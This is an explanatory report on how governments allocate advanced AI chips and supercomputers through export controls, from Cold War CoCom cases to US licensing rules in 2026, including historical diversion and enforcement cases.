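# Allocating advanced computing hardware among the United States, China, the EU and Russia: export-control precedents and enforcement problems

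## What is being allocated and who controls it

Governments use export controls on advanced computing hardware to decide which foreign buyers may have the fastest computers and chips, in what numbers and on what terms. The United States and its allies began to coordinate such controls in 1949, against the Soviet Union and other communist states. Since 2022 the controls have mainly targeted China and the chips that companies use to train artificial intelligence (AI). Russia, which invaded Ukraine that year, faces a near-total ban. Companies, most of them American, sell AI chips on a commercial market, and the US government decides which sales need its permission. No international body allocates the chips. How much computing power the United States, China, the European Union (EU) and Russia each get therefore depends first on how much their buyers can spend and then on US licences.

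### AI accelerators

An AI accelerator is a chip built for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Training means adjusting the billions of numbers inside a model until its outputs improve, and nearly all of that work is multiplying large grids of numbers. An accelerator does thousands of calculations at once, while an ordinary processor does a few at a time, very fast. The best-known accelerator is the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022. Newer chips have overtaken it, but analysts still count the world's stock of accelerators in "H100-equivalents".

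One chip is far too slow to train a large model. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, puts OpenAI's 2023 model GPT-4 in a class that took about 10²⁵ operations to train. An H100 manages at most about 10¹⁵ operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so a single one would need 10¹⁰ seconds, or a little over 300 years. According to CSIS, OpenAI used roughly 25,000 chips of an older, slower type. The same number of H100s would finish in under five days if they never stood idle. Real runs take weeks or months because each chip works on part of the problem and often sits idle while results are exchanged with the others. The speed of the memory and of the links between chips therefore matters nearly as much as the speed of the arithmetic, and developers usually place the chips close together in large data centres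 with their own power and cooling.

The standard argument for controlling this hardware rather than AI's other ingredients comes from *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024). Data, algorithms and finished models are information, so once someone has published or stolen them, further copies cost almost nothing. The paper's example is the US government's failed attempt in the 1970s to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm. Chips, however, are physical objects that officials can count and rate by speed. A large cluster draws too much electricity to hide easily, and two users cannot have the same computing power at the same moment. Very few companies can make the chips, so a government that wants to cut off supply has only a few manufacturers to watch.

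I would be wrong to treat that as settled, and the paper does not.

The paper lists faster algorithms, smuggling and the incentive to build a rival supply among the limits of the approach. Exclusion is also difficult in principle, because whoever holds a chip decides who may use it. A government can block a chip's export, but after delivery the buyer can resell the chip or rent out time on it.

### The supply chain

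The first step is design. *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), a count of the world's leading accelerators by the research group Epoch AI, covers chips from five designers. Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon are American, and Huawei is Chinese. None of the four American firms manufactures its own chips.

The factories need lithography machines, which use light to print circuit patterns on discs of silicon called wafers. The finest patterns require extreme ultraviolet (EUV) light, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of EUV machines, according to International Business Times Australia's *ASML Says Customers Express Interest in Orders for 2029 and 2030* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *ASML reports record $13 billion quarter, vows to expand capacity* (2026) reports that ASML earned €4.1 billion from 17 of them in the third quarter of 2026, or about €240 million each. Taiwan took 32%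 of ASML's equipment sales that quarter, South Korea 31%, China 23% and the United States 13%. China's orders are for older types of machine because the Dutch government has not allowed EUV machines to be exported there. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, told analysts in October that a major Chinese competitor was still unlikely, according to Asianet Newsable's *ASML CEO Says China Competition Risk Is ‘Pretty Low’* (2026). He has an obvious interest in investors believing this, but he also said that losing access to ASML's tools would give Chinese firms more reason to try to compete.

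TSMC of Taiwan dominates contract chipmaking. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) estimates its share of revenue in the second quarter of 2026 at 72.5%, against 5.9% for Samsung of South Korea and 5.4% for SMIC of China. These shares cover chips of every kind, including cheap ones for televisions and laptops, so they are a poor guide to who can make accelerators. SMIC is close behind Samsung in revenue, but TrendForce attributes SMIC's growth largely to parts for PCs and the lesser chips that surround AI processors. TSMC's rivals at the most advanced level include Intel and Samsung, which both had chips of the 2-nanometre generation on the market in early 2026, according to TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026).

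Accelerators also need high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory chips placed right beside the processor. Three companies supply nearly all of it. EconoTimes' *Samsung Narrows SK hynix’s HBM Revenue Lead as Share Reaches 33%* (2026) gives second-quarter shares of 50% for SK hynix and 33% for Samsung, both South Korean, and 18% for the American firm Micron (the figures add up to 101%, presumably through rounding). Samsung may have overtaken SK hynix in the third quarter, according to an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein, based on Korean export statistics and reported in Kwon's *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석* (2026). The Korea Times' *Samsung retains top spots in global DRAM market in Q3* (2026) gives China's CXMT 9% of the wider market for DRAM, the ordinary working memory of computers, but CXMT has no visible share in the HBM figures. The US government put HBM under export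 control in December 2024, as the law firm Squire Patton Boggs explained at the time.

Packaging joins the processor and its memory on a shared base. TSMC leads here too, with a process called CoWoS. *Foundry 2.0* (Zeng, 2026) puts its capacity target at 125,000 wafers a month. ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026) cites S&P Global's view that neither packaging nor memory has kept pace with demand. While the shortage lasts, each accelerator that goes to one country leaves one fewer for buyers elsewhere.

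Server makers then mount the accelerators in servers, eight to a machine in the usual H100 design and 72 to a cabinet in some newer Nvidia systems. Most of these firms are Taiwanese, such as Foxconn and Quanta, or American, such as Dell and Supermicro. US rules cover the servers as well as the chips.

The supply chain ends at the data centres. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Google alone had the equivalent of about 5 million H100s, roughly a quarter of the total, which implies a world stock of around 20 million. Chinese companies had just over 5%. That figure understates what they can use because it leaves out smuggled chips and any capacity they rent abroad, though Epoch AI doubts that smuggling could close much of the gap. Computing power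 is not always located in its owner's country. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, put just over half of AI data-centre capacity on US soil in early 2025, and American companies have been building in Malaysia, the Gulf and elsewhere.

### The four powers

The United States designs most of the chips, owns most of the installed computing power and writes most of the rules, but it does not make most of the hardware. Its authority over a chip that TSMC produces in Taiwan depends on the cooperation of the governments concerned and on the foreign direct product rule, which claims legal authority over goods that foreigners make with American technology. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR), which cover civilian goods that also have military uses. BIS does not always write the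 rules on its own. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS described its November 2026 rule on chips in foreign data centres as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council.

The EU is both a supplier and a customer. Every advanced chip factory depends on ASML, which is based in the EU, but the Dutch government, not Brussels, decides whether to license its machines for export. European buyers depend on American designs for accelerators. The United States treats EU members as allies but does not trust them all equally. Its quota rule of January 2025 gave some members free access and put caps on others.

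China is restricted in the chips it can buy and is building its own supply chain. BIS has said it aims to limit China's ability both to purchase advanced chips and to manufacture them. China has made the most progress in chip design and ordinary fabrication. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei overtook Nvidia as the largest source of AI computing power in China over the year to April 2026. However, the comparison uses the chips' rated speeds, which may overstate their performance, and official Nvidia shipments had stopped for part of that time. China can also withhold supplies from others, since it refines most of the world's gallium and germanium, which chipmakers and other electronics firms need. It began requiring export licences for both metals in August 2023 and for several rare earths in 2025.

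Russia is a restricted buyer with far fewer alternatives. It has no factory that can make anything close to a modern accelerator, and no foreign supplier depends on its chips, so it must buy from China or obtain Western goods through third countries.

### How a licence decision works

Most American commercial exports need no licence, according to BIS. To find out whether a particular sale does, the seller works through the questions in *Part 732* of BIS's EAR. Suppose a data-centre company in Malaysia orders accelerator servers from an American dealer.

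The dealer first classifies the goods. Controlled products have a number on the Commerce Control List. Advanced accelerators generally fall under 3A090, and computers that contain them under 4A090. The dealer can classify the goods without asking BIS, but a mistake does not excuse selling them without a required licence.

Whether a licence is needed also depends on the destination. For many goods, the dealer checks the Commerce Country Chart, a table of countries in which an X means that a licence is required. Until November 2026, advanced accelerators needed one for about 40 countries, according to The Legal 500's *'AI Diffusion' 2.0* (2026). Malaysia joined the list on 19 November, as did Indonesia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, but American companies that report their shipments are exempt.

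A seller may need a licence because of who the user is, whatever the destination. BIS's Entity List names organisations that may not receive controlled goods without a licence. In October 2023 BIS added 13 for their work on chips and AI, according to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* (2023). In May 2025 it warned that foreign firms could be added for training certain AI models on behalf of Chinese companies, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. A seller also needs a licence, even for a delivery to Malaysia, if the buyer's ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or in Country Group D:5, the EAR's list of countries under a US arms embargo. D:5 contains China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and 18 others, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026).

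Last, the dealer asks what the buyer will do with the servers. Using them for work on weapons of mass destruction has long been forbidden. Since November 2026, the dealer has also needed a licence if it knows the data centre will provide companies from those same countries with more computing power than a set limit equal to about 750 H100s.

If any answer indicates that the sale needs a licence, the dealer checks for a licence exception, which is a standing permission for certain kinds of sale. An exception can remove a requirement based on the destination, but generally not one based on a forbidden user or use. If no exception applies, the dealer applies for a licence to BIS, which consults the Departments of State, Defense and Energy. The regulations usually specify how officials should review the application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse unless the applicant gives them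 a strong reason not to. Under a "presumption of approval", they approve unless there is a strong reason to refuse, and under "case by case" review they start with no presumption. BIS can then grant the licence, refuse it, or grant it with conditions, such as a limit on who may use the servers. Breaking a condition violates the EAR.

Sellers do most of the work of determining whether a sale needs a licence. Officials review a sale in advance only when the seller has honestly and correctly concluded that it needs one.

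### Denial, quota and conditional sale

Governments have used these powers to allocate hardware in three ways. The first is denial, in which a country or company gets nothing above a set level of performance. Russia is in this position, and China has been for Nvidia's best chips. Denial can come from an outright ban or, more often, from a presumption that officials will refuse every application, which a later government can relax without changing the law.

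A quota lets a country buy freely up to a ceiling. The Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, and CSIS calculates that it would have allowed each middle-tier country 49,901 H100-equivalents through 2027. BIS announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule, and formally withdrew it in November 2026, as Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) describes. National quotas for AI chips have never operated, so they can be judged only on their design.

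In a conditional sale, the government allows a purchase it could have blocked and asks for something in return. In December 2025, President Donald Trump said that Nvidia could sell the H200, a more powerful version of the H100, to approved customers in China if the United States received 25% of the proceeds. A month later, BIS switched to reviewing applications for these sales case by case, with security and supply requirements, according to ABC News.

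The categories partly overlap. Companies in the middle tier of the AI Diffusion Rule could have exceeded their country's ceiling by accepting security conditions, and a licence for a conditional sale can cap the number of chips. But each category requires different work from enforcement officials. Denial fails if any chips arrive, so officials have to look for undeclared shipments. A quota also requires them to keep a running count of the chips in each country. A condition on use requires them to keep checking, for years after delivery, where the chips are and who is using them.

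## Cold War controls on computers, 1949–1994

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), founded in Paris in 1949, gave the United States and its allies a common procedure for deciding which computers communist countries could buy. NATO soon had a military reason to maintain it. The alliance could not match the Warsaw Pact's troop numbers and chose in the early 1950s to rely on better weapons (Wallerstein and Snyder, *The Evolution of U.S. Export Control Policy*). That advantage would last only while the other side could not buy the same technology. By 1990 CoCom had 17 members: all of NATO except Iceland, plus Japan and Australia (Finkler, Boezer and colleagues, *Technology Transfer in a Changing National Security Environment*, 1990).

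### How CoCom worked

The members kept three common lists, for munitions, atomic energy, and industrial goods with both civilian and military uses. They began controlling computers in 1958, according to *Computers for China* (Gong, 2025), a history based on archives in five countries. The controls set limits on properties such as processing rate and memory, and the members revised these limits at periodic reviews.

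National governments, not CoCom, issued export licences. A French manufacturer applied to the French government and an American one to the US Commerce Department. If the machine was below the common limit, the national government decided alone. If it was above the limit, the government had to ask the other members for an exception, which allowed a one-time sale of a listed item for civilian use. Decisions required unanimity, so any delegation could block a rival country's sale by objecting.

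No treaty bound CoCom's members, as Galeev and Sastry point out in *The Cold War History of Export Controls*, and only the United States controlled the re-export of its goods by foreign buyers. CoCom could not fine or expel a government that ignored its lists. The Battle Act of 1951 gave Washington some leverage by threatening to cut off economic aid to countries that would not cooperate, but the threat meant less once Europe had recovered and no longer needed the aid.

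National Security Decision Memorandum 247, a White House directive of March 1974, set the terms on which the United States would grant exceptions. The CIA's *Soviet Clandestine Collection of Embargoed Technology* (1976) reproduces it. The United States proposed raising the ceiling for a simplified procedure from 8 million to 32 million bits processed per second. CoCom would approve a sale below the ceiling automatically after 28 days if three conditions held. The exporting government had to vouch for the user and the use. The buyer had to sign a statement promising peaceful use, access to the computer room and notice of any significant change. The seller had to visit every month, or every quarter for slower machines, and report back. Faster computers needed individual review. The directive kept the strictest limits for the knowledge and equipment needed to make computers and chips, since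 a country that had those could make its own.

Members also used the veto to pursue commercial rivalries. In July 1978 the United States asked CoCom to approve an IBM 370/138 for a factory in Shenyang. Japan objected that IBM's Japanese subsidiary had assembled the machine from parts made outside the United States, so the application should come from Japan. West Germany, which had had similar disputes with IBM, sided with Japan. The United States withdrew its request, Japan submitted one for the same computer, and CoCom approved it.

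### From stricter treatment of China to preference

During the Korean War the allies embargoed more goods for China than for the Soviet Union, and a separate committee, ChinCom, administered the extra controls. The allies dropped this "China differential" in 1957. At the end of the 1960s they introduced a new one, covering 42 items, in the hope of hindering Chinese nuclear tests. After President Richard Nixon began to seek better relations with Beijing, the allies abolished ChinCom in January 1972, and by March 1975 they had removed every item from the differential except computers.

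Washington then treated two American computers differently, though they were about equally sophisticated. In September 1975 a US review board refused to let Burroughs sell China its B-7700. Gong explains that the machine had many possible uses, so US officials wanted strict safeguards at the site, which China would not accept. Control Data's French subsidiary had agreed in 1974 to supply China with a Cyber 172 and software for offshore oil surveys for $6.7 million. This sale was easier to approve because the computer had a narrower purpose, and the French government pressed Washington hard. The Commerce Department at first asked for official limits on use for at least three years after installation. Control Data offered instead to keep one technician on site for 18 months, with possible visits afterwards. The Chinese importer agreed in principle but refused to give the technician unrestricted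 access.

In an October 1976 memorandum in the CIA file, the White House acknowledged that a Control Data computer sale to China met neither the normal safeguards requirement nor the rule that China and the Soviet Union be treated alike. President Gerald Ford approved it anyway, because the State Department thought the sale would serve American foreign policy and the Defense Department thought the conditions would make any military contribution insignificant. The US delegate withdrew his objection in CoCom eight days later. Control Data did not deliver the computer until September 1979.

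By then the United States was moving towards an open preference for China, and the other members agreed to it after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979. In 1982 Washington and Tokyo cleared the Hitachi M-180 and the IBM 3033 for China, although according to Gong both were powerful enough to help with nuclear development. Washington now cared more about having China as a counterweight to the Soviet Union, even though China was no less likely to use computers for military purposes.

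### France and the Control Data 6600

The United States also unilaterally refused computers to France, an ally and fellow member of CoCom. President Charles de Gaulle was building a nuclear force outside NATO's control, and the White House's *National Security Action Memorandum No. 294* (1964) ordered US agencies to keep American sales and exchanges from helping France develop warheads or strategic missiles. The order covered help that would significantly affect the "timing, quality or costs" of the French effort, or would mark the United States as a major supplier.

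France's Atomic Energy Commission wanted a Control Data 6600, the fastest computer in the world when it came out in 1964. Late that year, Secretary of State Dean Rusk discussed two computer sales to France, without naming the models, in a letter to the president's national security adviser (*Letter From Secretary of State Rusk to the President’s Special Assistant*). He asked whether refusal would hold back the French programme enough to justify interfering with trade, but had not made up his mind. He recommended quick approval of another French request, for 63 kilograms of uranium-235. A 1959 agreement covered the uranium but not the computers. The amount of uranium was of marginal use to the programme, and refusing it would look like a broken promise.

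The US government refused France the CDC 6600 for weapons work. Treasury Secretary Henry Fowler and the French minister Michel Debré then exchanged letters confirming the bar on advanced computers for nuclear weapons design. Fowler cited American policy and the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests, which France had not signed. Lodal and Sonnenfeldt reviewed the arrangement in 1975 in *Memorandum From Jan Lodal of the National Security Council Staff* and saw little basis for the treaty argument, so the refusal had rested on policy, which a president could change.

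De Gaulle's government launched a national computer programme, the Plan Calcul, in 1966. One motive was the US refusal to let France buy a Control Data 6600 computer for its nuclear weapons programme, and another was the American company General Electric's takeover of Bull, France's main computer maker, in 1964. The government hoped to create a normal commercial industry, but according to the history *Plan Calcul* (2022), it ended up as the programme's funder, entrepreneur and customer. France tested its first hydrogen bomb in August 1968 despite the refusal, though it is unclear how much sooner it might have done so with the 6600.

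The Nixon administration secretly began to help the French nuclear programme (Wilson Center, *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975*), but the computer policy stayed in force. In 1974 Henry Kissinger, by then Secretary of State, told the French that he would sympathetically consider the sale of a Control Data 7600. Officials had advised IBM that year to drop its own talks with the French weapons programme, and when IBM learned what Kissinger had said, it demanded equal treatment. In May 1976 Kissinger recommended an exception open to any American manufacturer (*Memorandum From Secretary of State Kissinger to President Ford*). He argued that a refusal might slow the French nuclear programme somewhat but would not stop it, because France could try combining several less powerful American computers it already owned. Ford marked no decision on the memorandum.

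### The Soviet Union and the Cyber 76

The Soviet Union spent three years trying to buy a Cyber 76, essentially Control Data's 7600 under a later name. The price was $13 million, and the declared use was a weather-forecasting system sponsored by the United Nations. Time reported in 1977 that Control Data had promised to have its own technicians look after the computer and to program it to raise an alarm if anyone tried to change its task.

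Defense Department scientists objected to the sale. The Pentagon and the National Security Agency were using an earlier model, the Cyber 74, to interpret satellite data, help break codes and analyse the tracks of Soviet submarines. The Cyber 76 could perform up to 12 million operations a second. The best Soviet design in the general-purpose Ryad line could perform 1.5 million and was not yet in use. President Jimmy Carter had at first favoured the sale but changed his mind, and the Commerce Department refused the licence.

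Time called this a sound decision, partly because Soviet engineers might have learned from the machine while designing their own. The military risk is harder to judge. Weather forecasting was a real need, but a computer fast enough for it could also do weapons calculations, and no one could guarantee that technicians would notice every misuse. An earlier interagency review in the CIA's files had objected to another large computer for the Soviet Union because use by the KGB was "both likely and unpreventable". The reviewers also feared that each approval would make the next refusal harder to defend.

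Governments blocked some computer sales mainly for political reasons. In 1978 Carter cancelled the sale of a $6.8 million Sperry Rand machine to the Soviet news agency Tass after Soviet courts sentenced dissidents, as Time's *Is trade a good weapon?* reported. After the invasion of Afghanistan, CoCom members agreed to propose no more exceptions for the Soviet Union while the occupation lasted. Restrictions eased only late in the Cold War. According to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. OKs Mainframe Sale to Soviets* (1990), Control Data obtained a licence in August 1990 to sell the Soviet Union six mainframes worth $32 million for analysing the safety of civilian nuclear reactors. They were the most powerful computers the West had ever sent there.

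### The US–Japan supercomputer arrangement

American and Japanese companies dominated the supercomputer market. If one government refused a sale that the other allowed, the buyer would still get a supercomputer, and the refusing country's manufacturers would lose the business. The two governments were already coordinating their procedures when President George H. W. Bush called for better joint controls in November 1990.

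The United States and Japan concluded new consultations on 6 June 1991. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Supercomputer Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) defined a supercomputer as a machine rated above 195 million theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), a speed calculated from its design. An H100 is rated at around five million times as many operations, although on lower-precision numbers. The two governments would simplify exports to many friendly countries. Buyers in countries that posed a security or proliferation concern, such as those outside the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, would have to accept strict safeguards, and the two governments would consult each other before every such sale. They could also forbid particular uses.

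The arrangement applied to more countries than CoCom's embargo because it was also meant to limit the spread of nuclear weapons and missiles. It was weaker in that the statement promised consultation but did not mention a veto. Consultation may have been enough with two main suppliers, but the governments already wanted to include several European countries whose firms were starting to make supercomputers.

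### A safeguards plan, step by step

*High-Performance Computing*, by Goodman, Levin and colleagues, describes the Supercomputer Safeguards Plan that US rules required for machines of 195 MTOPS or more. The paper separates measures that block misuse from measures that detect it. The team of American and Russian specialists, writing soon after the Cold War, included a mathematician from Arzamas-16, a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory.

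The first barrier was the computer room, which nationals of restricted countries could not enter. Those responsible for security controlled who received a password and decided which programs could run and under what conditions, so even authorised users could not freely load new ones. The computer had no connection to a network or to remote terminals, so users had to pass the physical checks to reach it.

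While a program ran, the system recorded its behaviour, including processor use and the movement of data in and out. It also recorded attempts at unauthorised access. Staff had to keep the logs secure and inspect them daily. The Los Angeles Times' *Supercomputer Export Curbs Planned* adds that the 1991 restrictions called for constant monitoring by security personnel, inspection of software and audits of what the computer had done.

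The logs could show that a program had run but were much less useful for determining its purpose. Goodman and colleagues say inspectors had long found it difficult to tell applications apart as they ran. Weather models and some weapons models both calculate the movement of gases, so a log of processor use could look innocent for either. An inspector would need to understand the program and its data, which a buyer might have good commercial reasons to keep private.

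The plan also depended on sellers, buyers and host governments, whose interests differed. Under the 1974 terms the seller's representatives made the visits, and a company that reported a violation might lose a customer. The buyer could bargain over access, as China had done with the Cyber 172. Goodman and colleagues thought the Soviet state had been able to control sensitive equipment but could not be trusted to do so, and that Russia in the early 1990s was more willing to control it but less able to. Institutions short of money might sell a machine for hard currency, whatever Moscow had promised.

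A buyer could avoid these controls by assembling a fast system from ordinary parts. Manufacturers had already sold more than a million transputers, British microprocessors designed to work together, and tens or hundreds of them could fit in a suitcase. At the Lawrence Livermore laboratory in California, a cluster of IBM workstations had replaced a Cray supercomputer. The software needed to make a large cluster useful was still hard to write, but the paper recommended greatly reducing controls on most products with sales of 100,000 units or more. Clustering was already a serious problem for export controls when CoCom closed in 1994, and it remained one under the US system of country tiers that followed.

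### Known diversions

Enforcement was weakest after a legal export. A draft Commerce Department study in the 1976 CIA file covered 51 cases, most of them involving computers, semiconductors or the equipment to make them. Nearly 80% involved illegal activity in Western Europe, typically after the goods had left the United States under a valid licence. More than half began with a tip from someone in the trade. The department had no systematic way of detecting deliberate diversion, and other CoCom governments were often slow to investigate or unwilling to let Americans investigate on their territory. Only five cases had closed after formal action, and those took almost 14 months on average.

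Werner Bruchhausen, a West German businessman, exploited this gap between 1977 and 1980. He used companies in California to buy semiconductor equipment, which his network sent through West Germany to the Soviet bloc. An American court later convicted him. In late 1983 West German and Swedish customs officers seized parts of a VAX-11/782, a powerful minicomputer from the American firm Digital Equipment Corporation. It had gone to South Africa under an export licence and was on its way to the Soviet Union. Galeev and Sastry say that both diversions directly helped Soviet missile and aerospace design. This is less plausible for the VAX, because customs officers intercepted parts of it on the way.

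The case with the largest political consequences involved machine tools. In the early 1980s Japan's Toshiba Machine and Norway's Kongsberg supplied computer-controlled equipment that helped make Soviet submarines quieter. The suppliers did not route the shipments through third countries to hide them. Norwegian officials registered the goods as spare parts for a civilian plant, and Japanese officials registered them as older models that CoCom did not control. The United States imposed trade sanctions on the suppliers and Japan tightened its own controls, although CoCom's rules provided for neither response.

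The best evidence of how much technology got past the controls came from a Soviet source whom French intelligence called Farewell, since customs cases cannot show this. According to Wallerstein and Snyder, he handed over the Soviet shopping list for Western technology for 1979–1981, including the roubles allotted to each item. The Reagan administration used this evidence to argue for tighter controls and put money and staff into CoCom. However, the list shows only what Soviet agencies wanted, and an agency that obtained a machine might not have been able to copy it.

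### Copying and the Soviet lag

The Soviet Union had begun copying before these cases. Its Ryad computers closely followed the IBM 360, introduced in 1964, and Time reported that KGB agents had apparently taken a 360 from West Germany in the late 1960s. Bohdan Szuprowicz, an adviser to American companies, thought Moscow was also buying single examples of the best computers it could legally import in order to copy them. Cappiello (2010) argues in *Minding the Gap* that changes in Western controls during the 1960s led to corresponding changes in Soviet technology policy. Copying saved design work and gave access to a large body of existing software, but it also meant starting from a machine that was already several years old.

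In 1977 Western experts put the Soviet lag in computing at three to ten years, depending on the technology, and did not think it was closing, even though the Soviet Union had invested about $10 billion in its computer industry between 1970 and 1975. The industry had an estimated 80 plants and 300,000 workers. Carl Hammer of the American manufacturer Sperry Univac considered Soviet computer design nearly equal to American design and attributed the lag to chips. American engineers could fit 10,000 to 50,000 components on a chip, while Soviet engineers could fit 500 to 2,000.

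Chipmaking was also the field in which the West was most determined to deny help, so the controls must explain some of the lag. Goodman and colleagues say that security policies on both sides forced Soviet designers to work largely on their own and without Western components. *Technology and East-West Trade* (1979), a study by the US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (OTA), concluded that the main obstacle to trade in general was the communist countries' shortage of hard currency, but it named computers as one of the few fields in which controls did matter.

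There is stronger evidence that the Soviet industry's own failings did more to hold it back. Soviet agencies obtained Western equipment and often used it badly. Galeev and Sastry describe a truck factory, military plants, the state tourist company and the Olympic Committee all pursuing the same IBM computer, and ministries asking several intelligence services for identical machines. In 1977, a senior Soviet planner complained in *Pravda* about idle computers, missing printers and poorly motivated staff. More stolen hardware would not have fixed these problems. Even in the early 1990s, the industry could not reliably mass-produce chips with more than about 30,000 transistors, while Intel's 386, on sale since the mid-1980s, had about 275,000. Goodman and colleagues found that by then the main barriers to Western workstations in Russia were price and a lack of people to repair them, which had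 little to do with export controls.

The controls probably widened a gap that would have existed without them. They had the greatest effect on the largest computers, which were hard to smuggle and harder to copy. Their effect on the Soviet military is less certain. According to the Russian paper, better models and algorithms compensated very successfully for slow machines in high-priority work. Its writers had reason to be proud of that work, and little of it had appeared in the West, where others could check it. If the paper is right, the controls hurt ordinary Soviet science and industry more than the weapons programmes that CoCom existed to hinder.

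## The four-tier system for supercomputers after 1995

CoCom closed in 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser body that replaced it in 1996, gave its members no veto over each other's sales. In October 1995 President Bill Clinton announced new US export rules for computers, which sorted nearly every country into four tiers and set a different limit on computer speed for each. The rules took effect in January 1996. The Biden administration returned to country tiers in January 2025, this time for AI chips.

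The limits below come from *Export Controls* (1998), one of several audits of the system by the General Accounting Office (GAO), which investigated federal programmes for Congress.

| Tier | Main members | Fastest computer a US company could sell without a licence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (28 countries) | Western Europe, Japan, Canada, Mexico, Australia, New Zealand | No limit |
| 2 (106 countries) | Latin America, South Korea, most of South-East Asia, South Africa, Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Slovenia | 10,000 MTOPS |
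| 3 (50 countries) | China, Russia and the rest of the former Soviet Union, India, Pakistan, the Middle East and North Africa, Vietnam, the rest of Eastern Europe | 7,000 MTOPS for civilian users; 2,000 MTOPS for military users and weapons programmes |
| 4 (7 countries) | Iran, Iraq, Libya, North Korea, Cuba, Sudan, Syria | Virtually none |

A desktop PC with a 350-megahertz Pentium II chip was rated at about 408 MTOPS in 1998, so tier 3's military limit equalled roughly five desktops and its civilian limit about 17.

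Officials assigned each country to a tier using six criteria: its weapons programmes, its membership of non-proliferation agreements, the quality of its own export controls, its relations with Washington, any United Nations sanctions, and its licensing history. All of Western Europe was in tier 1, including France, which had been unable to buy a Control Data 6600 for its weapons laboratory thirty years before. The eastern countries that later joined the EU started in different tiers. Poland, Hungary and the Czech Republic started in tier 2 and moved to tier 1 in July 1999. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania started in tier 3 with Russia and China, because they had been Soviet republics. Lithuania moved to tier 1 in 2001, and President George W. Bush's administration announced the same move for Latvia in January 2002.

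For the Baltic states, Tier 3 status seems to have meant paperwork more than denial. GAO's November 1999 audit, *Export Controls*, counts 73 fast computers that the U.S. government approved for the three countries in under two years. One, for Estonia, was rated at 14,868 MTOPS, well above the civilian limit.

### Sellers as judges of their own customers

Because tier 3 had two limits, the need for a licence could depend on the buyer. A company could ship a 5,000-MTOPS computer to a bank in Shanghai without a licence, but needed one to send the same computer to an army institute. The company itself had to determine which kind of customer it had, keep records, and report every quarter on sales that didn't need a licence.

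The four-tier system greatly reduced licensing work. The Commerce Department approved 395 licences for fast computers in fiscal 1995 and 42 in fiscal 1997, while exports rose from 301 machines to 3,330. GAO did not attribute the whole change to the new rules, and faster chips were raising a growing number of ordinary computers above the performance threshold each year. About 72% of the machines exported between January 1996 and September 1997 went to tier 1 countries and 5.5% to tier 3 countries, with 77 machines going to China.

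Sellers were poorly placed to screen buyers. When selling to China, a company often could not tell a civilian buyer from a military one without intelligence that only the U.S. government had. Many companies also sold through dealers. One manufacturer told the auditors that its foreign customers resold computers to users it could not identify, and another had reported the purpose of several sales only as "resale".

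### American computers in Russian weapons laboratories

Washington had refused to approve American computers for Russia's nuclear work, but in January 1997 the Russian atomic energy minister, Viktor Mikhailov, revealed that his ministry had bought two American supercomputers anyway. Jamestown Foundation's *Expose About Russian Purchase of Advanced U.S. Computers* adds that a month later another official admitted that the ministry had obtained one IBM machine through European middlemen. In October the New York Times reported that there were 16 of them at Sarov, the laboratory (formerly Arzamas-16) that designed the Soviet hydrogen bomb. By then the Commerce Department and the Customs Service were investigating, according to Los Angeles Times' *Computer Sale to Russia Weapons Lab Is Probed* (1997).

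IBM's Moscow subsidiary pleaded guilty on 31 July 1998 to selling the laboratory 17 computers without licences (some later accounts give 16). It admitted having reason to believe the laboratory would use them for nuclear weapons. It had told IBM's headquarters that the machines were for oil field research, according to court papers cited in *IBM Unit Admits It Made Illegal Sales* (Miller, 1998). Justice Department officials had no evidence that IBM's executives in the United States knew of the shipments, according to Physics Today (1998).

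The court fined the subsidiary $8.5 million and the Commerce Department added a civil penalty of $171,000, both the maximum for the charges. The department also barred the subsidiary from exporting for two years but suspended the ban, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *IBM East Europe/Asia Ltd. Fined $8.5 Million for Illegal Exports* (1998). The suspension mattered at least as much as the fine, because a company of IBM's size could easily pay $8.67 million, but two years without exports to the region would have hurt it much more.

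Recovering the computers was harder than punishing the seller. Russia declined to return them, and its officials insisted that Washington had promised access to such machines if Russia signed the nuclear test ban treaty. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. HPCs to Be Moved to Russian Civilian Center* reported that, in a September 1999 settlement with the United States, Russia agreed to move the computers from the weapons laboratory to a civilian "open computing center", also in Sarov.

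Russia's other main weapons laboratory, at Snezhinsk in the Urals, obtained four Challenge L computers from the Californian company Silicon Graphics in 1996 (FreightWaves' *California Shipper Fined $1 Million for Illegal Computer Exports*). The company pleaded guilty to two felonies in January 2003, more than six years after the sales. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, it paid a $1 million criminal fine and $182,000 in civil penalties, which also covered illegal exports to Israel and missing reports on sales to China, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

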